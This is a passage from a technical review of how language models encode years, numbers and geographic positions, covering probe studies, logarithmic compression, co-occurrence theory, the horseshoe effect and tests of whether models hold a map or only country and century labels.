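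In the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models, the probes mostly recovered the log-linear distance. In the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, the R² for the reference distance rose with depth until it roughly matched that for the log-linear distance. In the Qwen models, the probes recovered the log-linear distance first, in the early layers. The R² for the reference distance then rose in the middle layers and peaked late, while the R² for the log-linear distance fell sharply. Edit distance also became easier to recover in the later layers of several large models. Li and colleagues interpret this as a progression from the numerical values of years to a more abstract representation of time centred on the present.

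At the last token, though, the model is about to give its rating, so the activation should already contain much of the answer, and a probe can recover from it any formula that predicts the ratings. The late-layer results therefore mostly repeat the behavioural result and have the same first-digit problem. The early layers are more informative, but even there the probe predicts a distance between two years in the same prompt and doesn't measure how far apart the activations of two separate years are.

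Li and colleagues made that measurement on three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of years. The reference distance fit best for Qwen3-Embedding-8B (R² of 0.64, against 0.53 for edit distance and 0.49 for log-linear distance) and for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (0.57, against 0.54 and 0.45). Edit distance fit slightly better for Gemini-embedding-001 (0.54, against 0.52 for the reference distance and 0.37 for log-linear distance). Years in the distant past and future formed dense clusters.

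This result agrees with the ratings and doesn't rely on prompts that ask for a judgement. Li and colleagues take it as a sign that the text that models learn from already has an uneven temporal structure. But the embedding models are also neural networks that process the same digits, so the result could reflect either the structure of the text or the way such networks process numbers.

### Logarithmic coding of plain numbers

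Number ratings show compression more clearly than year ratings, because the numbers studied cover a wider range of ratios. In the study whose method Li and colleagues adapted, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, had six models rate every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Their formula for logarithmic distance was

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left|\log(x+\epsilon) - \log(y+\epsilon)\right|\right)$$

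with $\epsilon$ = 0.0001 so that it has a value at 0. For numbers well above 0, this is simply the difference divided by the larger number. It puts 10 and 20 at 0.5 apart, and 500 and 510 at 0.02.

On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61 per cent of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone 21 per cent, and the two together 73 per cent. Replacing logarithmic distance with the ordinary difference lowered the combined figure to 57 per cent. This drop is evidence of compression because the logarithm curves sharply between 0 and 999. The same comparison between 1525 and 2524 could not provide such evidence, because the logarithm is nearly straight over that range.

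The effect of digits depends on context. Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers in code form, either as integers, int(911), or as strings, str(911). Edit distance explained 16 per cent of the variance for integers and 31 per cent for strings. Switching from "number" to "year" may have a similar effect. Three models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) gave year ratings that fitted the reference distance better than their number ratings did, and in all three the fit to edit distance improved too. Marjieh and colleagues also used only numbers below 1,000, because their models store each of these as a single token. Four-digit years fall outside that range, so the way the tokenizer splits them could affect the ratings.

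Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the spacing of numbers directly in activations. He put each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five short sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and compared the distances between these averages with logarithmic and linear predictions. In the second half of Llama-3-8B, the logarithmic prediction fitted better at every layer, with an R² of 0.83 to 0.88 at the best layers, against 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear one. It also fitted better throughout the second half of Mistral-7B and, in a later check, Qwen2.5-7B. The logarithm of the number explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in distances, while the number of digits explained 8 to 15 per cent.

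The same pattern held for lengths and for durations from one second to a year, although durations were often slightly less compressed than they would be on a logarithmic scale. This result doesn't carry over to historical dates, because a date such as 1874 is a position on a calendar, not a quantity with a natural zero like a duration.

The probe results in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) are compatible with logarithmic spacing, although the paper concludes that the coding is linear. Its probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, for numerical stability, rather than the number itself. Cacioli adds that a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can recover values from it.

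His behavioural tests show that ratings and internal spacing can be only loosely connected. Mistral-7B had logarithmic spacing for numbers but did no better than chance when asked which of two ordinary numbers was larger, because it kept choosing the answer in the same position. Llama-3-8B without instruction training had spacing at least as logarithmic as the trained version's, but it also scored at chance on a comparison task. In Li and colleagues' study, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B failed to give meaningful year ratings, perhaps likewise because they did not follow the instructions.

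Spacing can also be present in a model's activations with little effect on its answers. Cacioli changed Llama-3-8B's activations along the direction that encodes the size of a number. At an early layer, this moved the answers about four times as much as changes in random directions did. At layer 23, where the spacing was most logarithmic, it moved them only 1.2 times as much. The temporal neurons that Li and colleagues found are mostly in middle and late layers, so their response to years doesn't by itself show that they produce the ratings.

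Prompted ratings are useful for comparing closed models and suggesting which patterns to look for. They are indirect evidence about internal structure, partly because the word "similar" doesn't specify what to compare. Two years can be similar because they are close in time, share digits, or fall within the same war.

### Separating time from number sense

A compressed timeline and a compressed number sense make different predictions once larger numbers no longer mean later dates. The Japanese calendar provides such a case, because its year numbers return to 1 with each new era. The Shōwa era began in 1926, so Shōwa 5 is 1930 and Shōwa 63 is 1988. Consider two pairs of years, each ten years apart:

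| Pair | Western years | Distance if the era number is compressed | Distance if time is compressed around 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shōwa 5 and 15 | 1930 and 1940 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Shōwa 53 and 63 | 1978 and 1988 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The model should rate the earlier pair as much less alike than the later pair if it compresses numbers, and the later pair as less alike if it compresses time. All four Western years begin with 19, so their first digits can't explain a difference between the pairs.

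This test works only if the model can handle the calendar. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* that GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and five models built mainly for Japanese converted Western years from 1868 to 2019 into Japanese ones almost perfectly. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B did much worse, so their ratings would be hard to interpret. Even the better models gave people's birth years more accurately in the Western calendar, so a model might convert both dates to Western years before comparing them. If its ratings followed the Western dates, that would rule out compression of the era numbers, but the model could still be comparing Western year numbers rather than periods of history.

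To test whether compressed number sense explains the compression, a researcher could choose pairs of well-known events the same number of years apart, name them without their dates, and measure the distance between the activations for the two events in each pair. The pairs would need to be similar in fame and subject, because two battles resemble each other more than a battle and a coronation do. If events in seventeenth-century pairs were still closer together than those in recent pairs, compressed number sense could not be the reason.

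Changing the date implied by a prompt can test which year a model's timeline is centred on. If the prompt is written as a letter from 1900, a timeline centred on the writer's own time should show its finest distinctions near 1900. Any effect of number sense should stay the same, because the digits of the years being compared do not change. If the finest distinctions stayed near 2010 or 2020, the result would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a fixed sense of the present or from how much people have written about recent years.

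## Tracing distortions to the training text

According to the skewed-text reading, a model's map and timeline are distorted because its training text is uneven. Testing this requires explaining how word counts turn into positions and predicting which errors a particular imbalance in the counts should cause. Psychologists began working on this with newspapers well before large language models existed.

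### Maps from newspapers and novels

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tested whether writers mention nearby cities together, or in similar contexts, more often than distant ones. They mapped 50 large US cities using samples of three to five million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, all from 1994 to 1996.

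Samples this small may never mention Memphis and Nashville in the same paragraph. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word appears in each paragraph and compresses the table of counts so that each word has a vector of 300 numbers. Two cities get similar vectors if they appear among similar words, even if they never appear together. Louwerse and Zwaan then drew a map from the cosines between these vectors using multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a plane so that their distances match a table of dissimilarities as closely as possible.

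The correlation between the recovered and real positions was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The best map therefore accounts for about 28 per cent of the variance in the cities' positions and the worst for about 8 per cent. Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville could look alike just because "Tennessee" follows both. As a check, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often pairs of the cities appeared within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. This gave a correlation of 0.32, so the signal, though weak, isn't limited to newspapers.

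The method also recovers only relative positions, so it can't distinguish a correct map from one with north and south reversed, as *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) points out. Gurnee and Tegmark dismissed this line of work as limited to a few hundred well-known cities, with fairly weak correlations.

In *Representing spatial structure through maps and language* (2012), Louwerse and Benesh studied Middle-earth, whose geography nobody can have learned by travelling. Some participants read Tolkien's text and others memorized a map, and both groups gave very similar estimates of where the cities were. Estimates computed from word statistics matched the readers' answers better than the map group's. The novels are probably an easy case, though, because they follow travellers from one place to the next, so the names of nearby places tend to appear close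 together in the text.

### From word counts to vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues turned the idea into a mathematical theory in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They counted how often any two of the 25,000 most common words in the English Wikipedia, a text of 2.7 billion words, appear within 16 words of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs.

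Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of all co-occurrences that involve words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ the overall shares of the two words. If the words were unrelated, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalized co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

The entry is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts, 1 for a pair that co-occurs three times as often, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs.

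Some of the same researchers had shown earlier that training a model like Word2Vec is approximately the same as factorizing this matrix. Training finds a vector for each word such that the dot product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) is close to the pair's entry in $M^*$. Anything one can prove about the matrix therefore carries over to the vectors.

The central assumption is that for words on a common scale, such as years or places, co-occurrence depends only on how far apart they are:

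$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\tilde{C}(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because sliding both words along the scale by the same amount changes nothing. If it held exactly, 1750 and 1760 would be as strongly associated as 1950 and 1960, after allowing for how often each year appears. In Wikipedia, the association between months or between years falls off roughly exponentially:

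$$C(\Delta x) = e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the distance and $\sigma$ is the distance over which the association falls to 37 per cent of its starting value. Karkada and colleagues had to add a constant to the data for calendar years before fitting this curve, because some entries in the matrix are negative.

### Why the components are waves

Multiplying a list of numbers, one for each year, by this matrix replaces each number with a weighted sum over all the years. Nearby years count most, so the multiplication smooths the list. Smoothing changes the shape of most patterns, but a symmetrical average of a sine wave is another sine wave with the same wavelength and a different height. The patterns that a matrix only rescales are its eigenvectors, and for $M^*$ these become the principal components of the word vectors.

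Smoothing nearly cancels fast waves, because their ups and downs fall within the same average, but it hardly affects slow ones. The slowest waves therefore become the leading components. Because January follows December, the two leading components for months are a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle a year, which form a circle when plotted against each other. Years don't repeat, so their leading components form an open curve.

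With the range of years rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the components alternate between $\sin(k_nx)$ and $\cos(k_nx)$ minus a constant. Their amplitude falls as the waves get faster:

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

A probe can recover the year from these waves by adding them up in the right proportions, as one can build a straight line out of sine waves. Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the error when a probe uses only the first $r$ components of an evenly spaced scale that joins up at the ends:

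$$1 - R^2 \le \frac{6}{\pi^2}\left[\left(\frac{r}{V_D}\right)^{1/D} - \frac{\sqrt{D}}{2}\right]^{-1}$$

For time, $D$ is 1 and $V_D$ is 2, and for places they are 2 and π. The formula guarantees an R² of 0.97 with 41 components for a timeline and about 1,350 for a map. To halve the error, a timeline needs about twice as many components and a map about four times as many. With the same number of components, a map should therefore lose more fine detail than a timeline.

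### How well the theory fits

Karkada and colleagues tested the error formula on Wikipedia word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, fitting each probe to 60 years and testing it on 60 others. The training error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. The test error jumped when the number of components reached the number of training years, a familiar sign of overfitting, and a ridge penalty removed the jump.

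They also compared the predicted waves with two Google models, the language model Gemma 2 2B and the embedding model EmbeddingGemma. In Gemma 2 2B, the months formed a circle and the years an open curve, much as in the word vectors. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components varied slowly across the country in both models. The theory predicted the components' wavelengths and relative sizes well, but usually not their absolute sizes.

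These comparisons rest mostly on the resemblance between plots. For the states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that association falls off exponentially with distance on the map, and chose the rate by eye, instead of using word counts. A model that had learned the states' positions from an atlas, and gave neighbouring states similar activations, would also have slowly varying leading components. The result for the states is compatible with the theory, but it doesn't show that word counts produced the pattern. The evidence for word vectors is much stronger, because their training uses only the counts. This also explains why Barenholtz found static embeddings to be a strong baseline for probes.

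Two patterns in Gemma 2 2B came from its tokenizer rather than the training text. The model reads years digit by digit, and it gave similar activations to years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935. For the states, the largest component of its activations mainly separated two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left this component out of their plots.

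### Bunching at the ends of a range

The theory implies that years can crowd together at both ends of a recovered timeline even if the text treats every year alike. This follows from how the leading sine wave behaves near the last year.

At the end of the range, every other year lies on the same side. Each of their contributions to the smoothed value fades at the rate $1/\sigma$ as one moves away from them, so the smoothed pattern must have a slope of $-1/\sigma$ times its own height there. A component keeps its shape under smoothing, so it must satisfy the same condition. For $\sin(kx)$ at $x=1$, this gives

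$$k\cos k = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\sin k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tan k = -\sigma k$$

The smallest positive solution for $k$ always lies between $\pi/2$ and $\pi$. The sine wave peaks where $kx = \pi/2$, so $x = \pi/(2k)$, which is less than 1. The component therefore rises more and more slowly, peaks before the last year and then falls, with the mirror image at the other end.

The table works this out for the years 1700 to 2020, the range that Karkada and colleagues plot, with three values of σ.

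| σ | Years in which the component turns | Year with the same value as 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 1750 and 1970 | 1920 |
| 160 years | 1736 and 1984 | 1948 |
| 320 years | 1723 and 1997 | 1974 |

With σ at 160 years, 1855 and 1865 are about nine times as far apart on this component as 1970 and 1980. The second component adds some distance at the ends, but even with both plotted, neighbouring years at the ends are only about half as far apart as those in the middle.

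This distortion barely lowers R². A probe that used only the leading component would have an R² of 0.95, yet it would date both 1948 and 2020 to about 1965 and never give a date after 1977. Adding the next sine wave raises R² to 0.99 and moves the estimate for 2020 to about 1989. With any finite number of waves, the predicted dates still move backward just before the end of the timeline.

The bunching disappears when one measures distances with all the components. The squared distance between two complete vectors is then

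$$\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert^2 = 2\left(1 - e^{-|x_i-x_j|/\sigma}\right)$$

which depends only on the gap between the years, wherever they lie in the range. The crowding therefore comes from discarding the faster waves. A researcher does this by plotting a few principal components, and the ridge penalty does it partially by shrinking the low-variance ones. A model can also do it by having too few dimensions to store the fast waves.

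Changing the range of years can show which of these is responsible. If the researcher's analysis causes the bunching, repeating it on the years 1700 to 1900 should move the upper bunch from around 2000 to just before 1900. Karkada and colleagues report that the shape of the curve doesn't depend much on the first and last years, as one would expect if the bunching moves with the range. Bunching that stayed at the same dates would have to come from the model or its text. This may be true of the dense clusters of distant years that Li and colleagues found in embedding models, since they compared complete vectors.

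Maps should have the same problem at their edges. When Karkada and colleagues worked out the vectors for a square grid of places, the grid was distorted at its edges but not at its centre. Places at the edge of the inhabited world, such as New Zealand and southern Chile, could therefore be misplaced even if writers covered them as thoroughly as France.

### The horseshoe effect

Statisticians knew of this kind of distortion long before language models. When they apply multidimensional scaling to items with a simple order, the items often form a horseshoe instead of a straight line. Archaeologists came across it when putting finds in date order, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. In one ecological survey of Belgium, the horseshoe closely followed altitude.

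Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) explained the effect in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, using votes in the 2005 US House of Representatives. They measured the distance $d$ between two legislators as roughly the share of roll calls on which the two disagreed. Small distances are informative, but once two legislators disagree on most votes, the exact distance means little. They therefore used $1-e^{-d}$, which levels off as $d$ grows. On the resulting plot, Democrats and Republicans each formed a horseshoe.

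They then proved that horseshoes arise whenever items have an underlying order and only the distances between near neighbours are accurate. Their model assumes legislators are evenly spaced from left to right. After the standard centring step, it uses the same exponential matrix as the theory of word vectors. The condition $\tan k = -\sigma k$ applies with $\sigma = 2$, so the leading coordinate reverses direction about 7 per cent of the way in from each end. In the real data, the most extreme legislators were also slightly back from the tips of the horseshoe, so position along the curve doesn't give the order exactly.

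Word counts have the same weakness as votes. Two years a decade apart appear together often enough for the count to be informative, but 1720 appears with 1950 about as rarely as with 1990, so the counts barely distinguish the two distances. Analysing such data therefore normally produces a curved timeline, and the curve alone is not evidence that a model represents history strangely. Ecologists routinely correct for the curve before they interpret the axes, and the same precaution makes sense here.

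### Removing the direct evidence

If the circle of months came only from sentences that mention two months, removing these co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every co-occurrence between two months to the level expected by chance, which makes those entries of the matrix $M^*$ zero. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment changed the matrix, not the text.

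With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Vectors with as many numbers as there are words could copy every entry of the matrix, including the zeros. Shorter vectors can keep only the patterns that many words share, and only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries were altered.

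In a smaller version, Karkada and colleagues used only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, and again recovered the circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work as substitutes for the seasonal words. As they added more seasonal words, the error fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of words.

They suggest that the same argument applies to geography, though they tested it only on months. Decoupes and colleagues suspect that African cities are misplaced because they seldom appear together in print. If the argument does apply to geography, adding some sentences that name Ouagadougou and Bamako together may do little to fix a model's map, even if Decoupes and colleagues are right about the cause. Thousands of other words, such as the names of languages, foods and companies, would still keep each city's position about the same. Correcting the map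 would probably take much more text about the region, with its ordinary vocabulary.

### Where the symmetry fails

Under the theory, a perfectly symmetrical text would produce a smooth curve or sheet with distortions only at the ends. Any other bend caused by the text must come from a break in that symmetry, which is the theory's central assumption.

Heavy coverage of a year doesn't by itself distort its position, because $M^*$ divides out the frequency of each word. A year that writers mention ten times as often as its neighbours, but alongside the same other words, keeps its place. In the Wikipedia vectors, however, the curve of years has kinks at both world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of articles about those events. Such articles presumably mention 1914 and 1918 together more often than other pairs of years four apart, which would draw the two closer.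 This is the clearest case in their paper of a distortion with a cause in the text, although they explained the kinks only after seeing them.

A language model can use context to avoid some of the distortions found in word vectors built from counts. For example, "May" is out of place among the months in the word vectors because "may" is also a verb. It is also out of place in Gemma 2 2B when the model sees only the month's name, but the distortion fades over the layers when the prompt begins "The month of the year is".

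Rarely mentioned regions have a different problem, because small counts are unreliable. If two town names should appear together 400 times, the actual count will typically be off by about 20, or 5 per cent. If they should appear together four times, it will typically be off by two, or 50 per cent. These errors go in every direction, so they should blur a region without moving its average position much. This agrees with the published measurements, which document blurring much better than the displacement of whole countries. Such blurring could be common, because the training data cover places unevenly. Decoupes and Guille cite an estimate that only 18.7 per cent of documents in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, can be tied to a location, and that rich, urban and English-speaking areas are clearly overrepresented.

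Louwerse and Zwaan found signs of the same pattern in the newspapers they studied. In the *New York Times*, the map correlation was 0.24 for the 33 least mentioned cities and 0.59 for the seven most mentioned. The least mentioned cities also had the lowest correlation in the other two papers. But the groups of frequently mentioned cities are so small, sometimes only five cities, that the size of the difference means little.

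Colonial and linguistic ties could shift places as well as blur them, because they add associations unrelated to distance. Dakar, for example, is about 2,140 km from Accra, where the official language is English, and 4,210 km from Paris. Suppose that association falls off exponentially with distance, with a σ of 3,000 km, and that sharing French doubles it. Doubling has the same effect as bringing two cities 3,000 × ln 2 ≈ 2,080 km closer, so Paris would appear about as close to Dakar as Accra does in the counts.

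Whether this distorts the recovered map depends on where the language's speakers live. In an appendix, Karkada and colleagues analyse a model in which words have both a season and a set of yes-or-no properties that are independent of it. The properties get separate components and leave the circle of seasons unchanged. If French speakers were spread evenly over the globe, a probe could likewise ignore the components for language and recover location from the rest. But French speakers are concentrated in a few regions, so the two kinds of component mix, and a probe can't fully separate them.

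### Predicting the errors and changing the text

Explaining a distortion after the fact is easy, because researchers can match almost any error to some imbalance in the training text. The claim that skewed text causes these distortions would have much better support if researchers could predict the errors from counts in that text before looking at the model.

Pythia suits this test because EleutherAI published its training text. One would count co-occurrences in that text, factorize the matrix and fit a probe to the resulting vectors. The direction and size of this probe's error for each town would predict the error in Pythia's map. The two sets of errors would agree to some extent whatever the cause, since the same regression shrinks both maps and the same list of places skews them. A fair test would therefore make a second set of predictions from a different body of text, such as French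 newspapers. If Pythia's errors matched the predictions from its own training text more closely than the second set, the probe and the list could not explain the difference.

A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the distortion moves. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* brings co-occurrence under experimental control to investigate which statistics a model needs to infer a map. For a language model, one could train several copies that differ only in their text, with a specific prediction for each change:

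- A model trained mainly on French should blur Senegal and Ivory Coast less than one trained mainly on English, and probably blur Ghana and Nigeria more.
- A model trained only on text from before 1914 should have no kink in its timeline at the First World War.
- If two models differ only in that one's text stops in 2015 and the other's in 2025, their reference years should differ too.

Louwerse and Zwaan did an early version of this by comparing their three newspapers. The pattern of regional errors depended on the newspaper, and this interaction was statistically significant. The *Los Angeles Times* produced larger errors in the West than the two New York papers did, and smaller ones in the Northeast and Midwest. They had expected this pattern because an earlier study had found that Texans misjudged the location of Mexican places more than Albertans did.

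This result supports the claim that the text shapes the errors, but it contradicts the idea that more coverage always gives a better map. The *Los Angeles Times* presumably writes more about the West than the New York papers do, yet its map of the West was worse. A local paper may mention nearby cities in so many kinds of story that distance has less influence on which words appear together. The comparison is also small, with only three cities in the Northeast, and the recovered maps were poor overall.

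Training an existing model on additional text takes less compute than training a new model. The experiments by Chu and colleagues with descriptions of Los Angeles and London suggest that new text can create spatial structure that was not apparent before. Testing whether skewed text causes the distortions would require deliberately uneven additional text, such as many descriptions of one district that use the vocabulary of another. The results would support this explanation only if the distortion appeared where the counts predict it.

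Changing the language of the prompt is easier still, but it tests the effect of the prompt rather than the training text. Decoupes and Guille fitted probes to 100 French cities and tested them on 900 others. Errors were generally smaller when the prompt asked for coordinates in French than in English, except with Llama 3.1 8B. The training text was the same in both cases, so the difference shows that the wording of a question affects how much location information a probe can recover from an activation. A comparison between models trained on different languages would have to keep the language of the prompt fixed, or this effect could be mistaken for an effect of the training text.

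## Testing whether the model has a map or only country and century labels

The training text may explain a distortion in the recovered map, but that wouldn't show that the model itself contains the map. A model might store only which country a place is in and which century a person lived in. The map's geography and chronology would then come entirely from the probe, which learns from true coordinates and dates. This country-label hypothesis is the most precise version of the view that the model has no map, and researchers can test its predictions.

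### How labels can imitate a map

Gurnee and Tegmark expect Llama-2 to have an almost independent yes-or-no feature for each country. In the simplest case, the model adds a direction $u_c$ to the activation of every place in country $c$. These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another and to the rest of the activation, $r_i$. A probe for latitude can then build its weights $w$ from the average latitude $\varphi_d$ of each country $d$:

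$$a_i = u_c + r_i, \qquad w = \sum_d \varphi_d\, u_d, \qquad w \cdot a_i = \varphi_c$$

Every product except the one for the place's own country is zero, so the probe puts Norwegian towns at about 62 degrees north and Kenyan towns near the equator, even though the activations don't encode that Norway is north of Kenya. If a researcher swapped the two countries' latitudes in the probe's training data, the probe would fit the false map equally well. The activations of Llama-2-7B contain 4,096 numbers, more than enough for a separate direction for each of the 273 countries and territories among Barenholtz's test places, or for each of 29 centuries.

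### The group-mean predictor

A group-mean predictor shows how accurate a probe could be with only country labels. It gives every town the average position of its country's towns in the training set. In the latest version of his paper, Barenholtz reports an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude with this predictor, compared with 0.88 for both with Llama-2-7B. The predictor does so well because most countries are small relative to the planet. Only 4 per cent of the variance in latitude and 3 per cent in longitude lies within countries.

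Century labels do even better. If deaths are spread evenly over a century, their standard deviation is 100/√12, or about 29 years, compared with roughly 450 years for the whole list of historical figures. Differences within centuries therefore make up about (29/450)² = 0.4 per cent of the variance, and a predictor given only the century has an R² of 0.996. Even a predictor given only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or after 1400 has an R² of 0.80, slightly more than Llama-2-7B's 0.78.

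These comparisons show that a high R² on these lists is weak evidence of a map, because it requires little beyond the right country or century. Good ordering within continents is also weak evidence. Within continents, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes is 0.80 for Llama-2-7B and 0.92 for the group-mean predictor. This doesn't show that Llama-2-7B encodes less geographic information than a list of countries, because the group-mean predictor is given the correct country for every town, whereas the model has to infer it from the name.

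### Order within countries and centuries

Barenholtz therefore tested the predictions within each country by subtracting the country's average from the predicted and true positions of its towns, then correlating the remainders. A predictor that puts all of a country's towns at one point scores 0 on this test. He did the same for people within each century.

He also compared language models with static embeddings. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, by Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, had earlier made this comparison using 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories. For cities, a linear probe on Word2Vec had an error 50 per cent lower than with shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 36 per cent for GPT-2 and 56 per cent for BERT-large, the best of the five language models on this test. The average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 km, small enough to identify the right continent but not the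 right country.

Gurnee and Tegmark gave little weight to this result because the largest model in the study had 345 million parameters, about 0.5% as many as Llama-2-70B. But they didn't test static embeddings on their own lists. Barenholtz later did, and averaged word vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

He also used Wikipedia2Vec's article vectors to avoid the problem of shared names. The table covers the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have such a vector. Paired numbers are for latitude and longitude.

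| Source of the vectors | Places: R² | Within-country correlation | Year of death: R² | Within-century correlation | Median error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 |
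| Wikipedia2Vec, articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

Article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and, within the margin of error, Llama-2-7B on year of death. None of these sources orders places well within a country or people well within a century. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's correlation of 0.36 for latitude accounts for 13 per cent of the variance. Within centuries, no source accounts for more than 2 per cent of the variance in year of death. The language models' lead over word vectors comes mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations could also do.

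The within-country correlation also gives large countries the most weight, because a town in Russia can be thousands of kilometres from the country's average position, much farther than any town in Belgium can be from Belgium's. A model that encoded only which US state or Russian region each town is in could therefore score well.

One objection to Barenholtz is that article vectors have an unfair advantage. He had already matched each name to the right Wikipedia article, whereas a language model must infer which place or person a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as does the list of places. Barenholtz accepts the objection and calls the vectors an existence proof, not a competitor of equal capacity. They show that associations can produce most of a probe's accuracy once someone has identified the place.

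His results partly support the reply. Identifying the article raises Wikipedia2Vec's own scores considerably, so a language model that ties with article vectors is good at recognising names, but that doesn't mean it has a map. Llama-2-7B's advantage over article vectors on places is harder to explain by name recognition. Its R² is 0.11 higher (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.24), and its median error is less than a third as large.

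### Leaving out a country or a century

A held-out group test removes a whole country or period from the probe's training data. Suppose the model represents each country with an independent label, and the training data contains no French towns. Ridge regression then gives the direction for France no weight, so the probe should place French towns near the average position of the other places.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six of their lists. The table gives the average proximity error with the group included in training and with it left out.

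| List | Group left out | 7B, included | 7B, left out | 70B, included | 70B, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | State | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films, books | Decade | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
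| Headlines | Year | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For held-out countries, the error with Llama-2-70B is 0.164, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. But a probe that put every held-out town at the average position of the list would also beat random guessing. Judging by the number of places on each continent, that position is somewhere in North Africa. If the probe put an American town there, the places predicted closer to the town's true location would mostly be other American ones, about 31 per cent of the list. For an African town, far fewer places would be predicted closer. Averaged over countries, this guess would have an error of very roughly 0.2 to 0.25, so Llama-2-70B does only a little better.

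The probe put held-out countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the probe reads a feature the model has learned and memorizes only the conversion to degrees. Labels for larger regions could produce the same pattern. Suppose the average latitude is 28 degrees, a label for Europe adds 20, and a label for Norway adds another 14. A probe trained without Norway would add only the 20 degrees for Europe, so it would correctly put Norwegian towns north of the average, but at 48 degrees, near the latitude of Paris, instead of 62. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of labels that doesn't follow national borders could explain their result.

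Leaving a century out of the probe's training data hardly changes the error, which is evidence against independent century labels. With such labels, a probe trained without anyone from the eighteenth century would date Mozart's death near the average for the list, which is probably in the fifteenth. Neighbouring centuries must therefore share something in the activations. It could be a position on a timeline or it could be vocabulary, since people who died in 1791 and 1810 knew many of the same wars, rulers and inventions.

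Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture lies between labels and a continuous map. They suggest that the model has a hierarchical mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest points at each scale. Larger models would have more points and finer scales, down to neighbourhoods within cities. A town could then lie between two reference points, for example as 70 per cent one and 30 per cent the other, whereas on-or-off labels would give the same position to all towns that share them.

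Testing towns near a border between regions could show whether such intermediate activations exist. Gurnee and Tegmark also propose examining versions of a model saved during training, to see whether separate features for countries and regions appear first and later form a coherent arrangement.

### Leaving out a continent or a long period

Barenholtz held out larger groups, removing each of five continents in turn, and computed a single R² from all the held-out predictions. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both with a random split. Article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68, and GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89.

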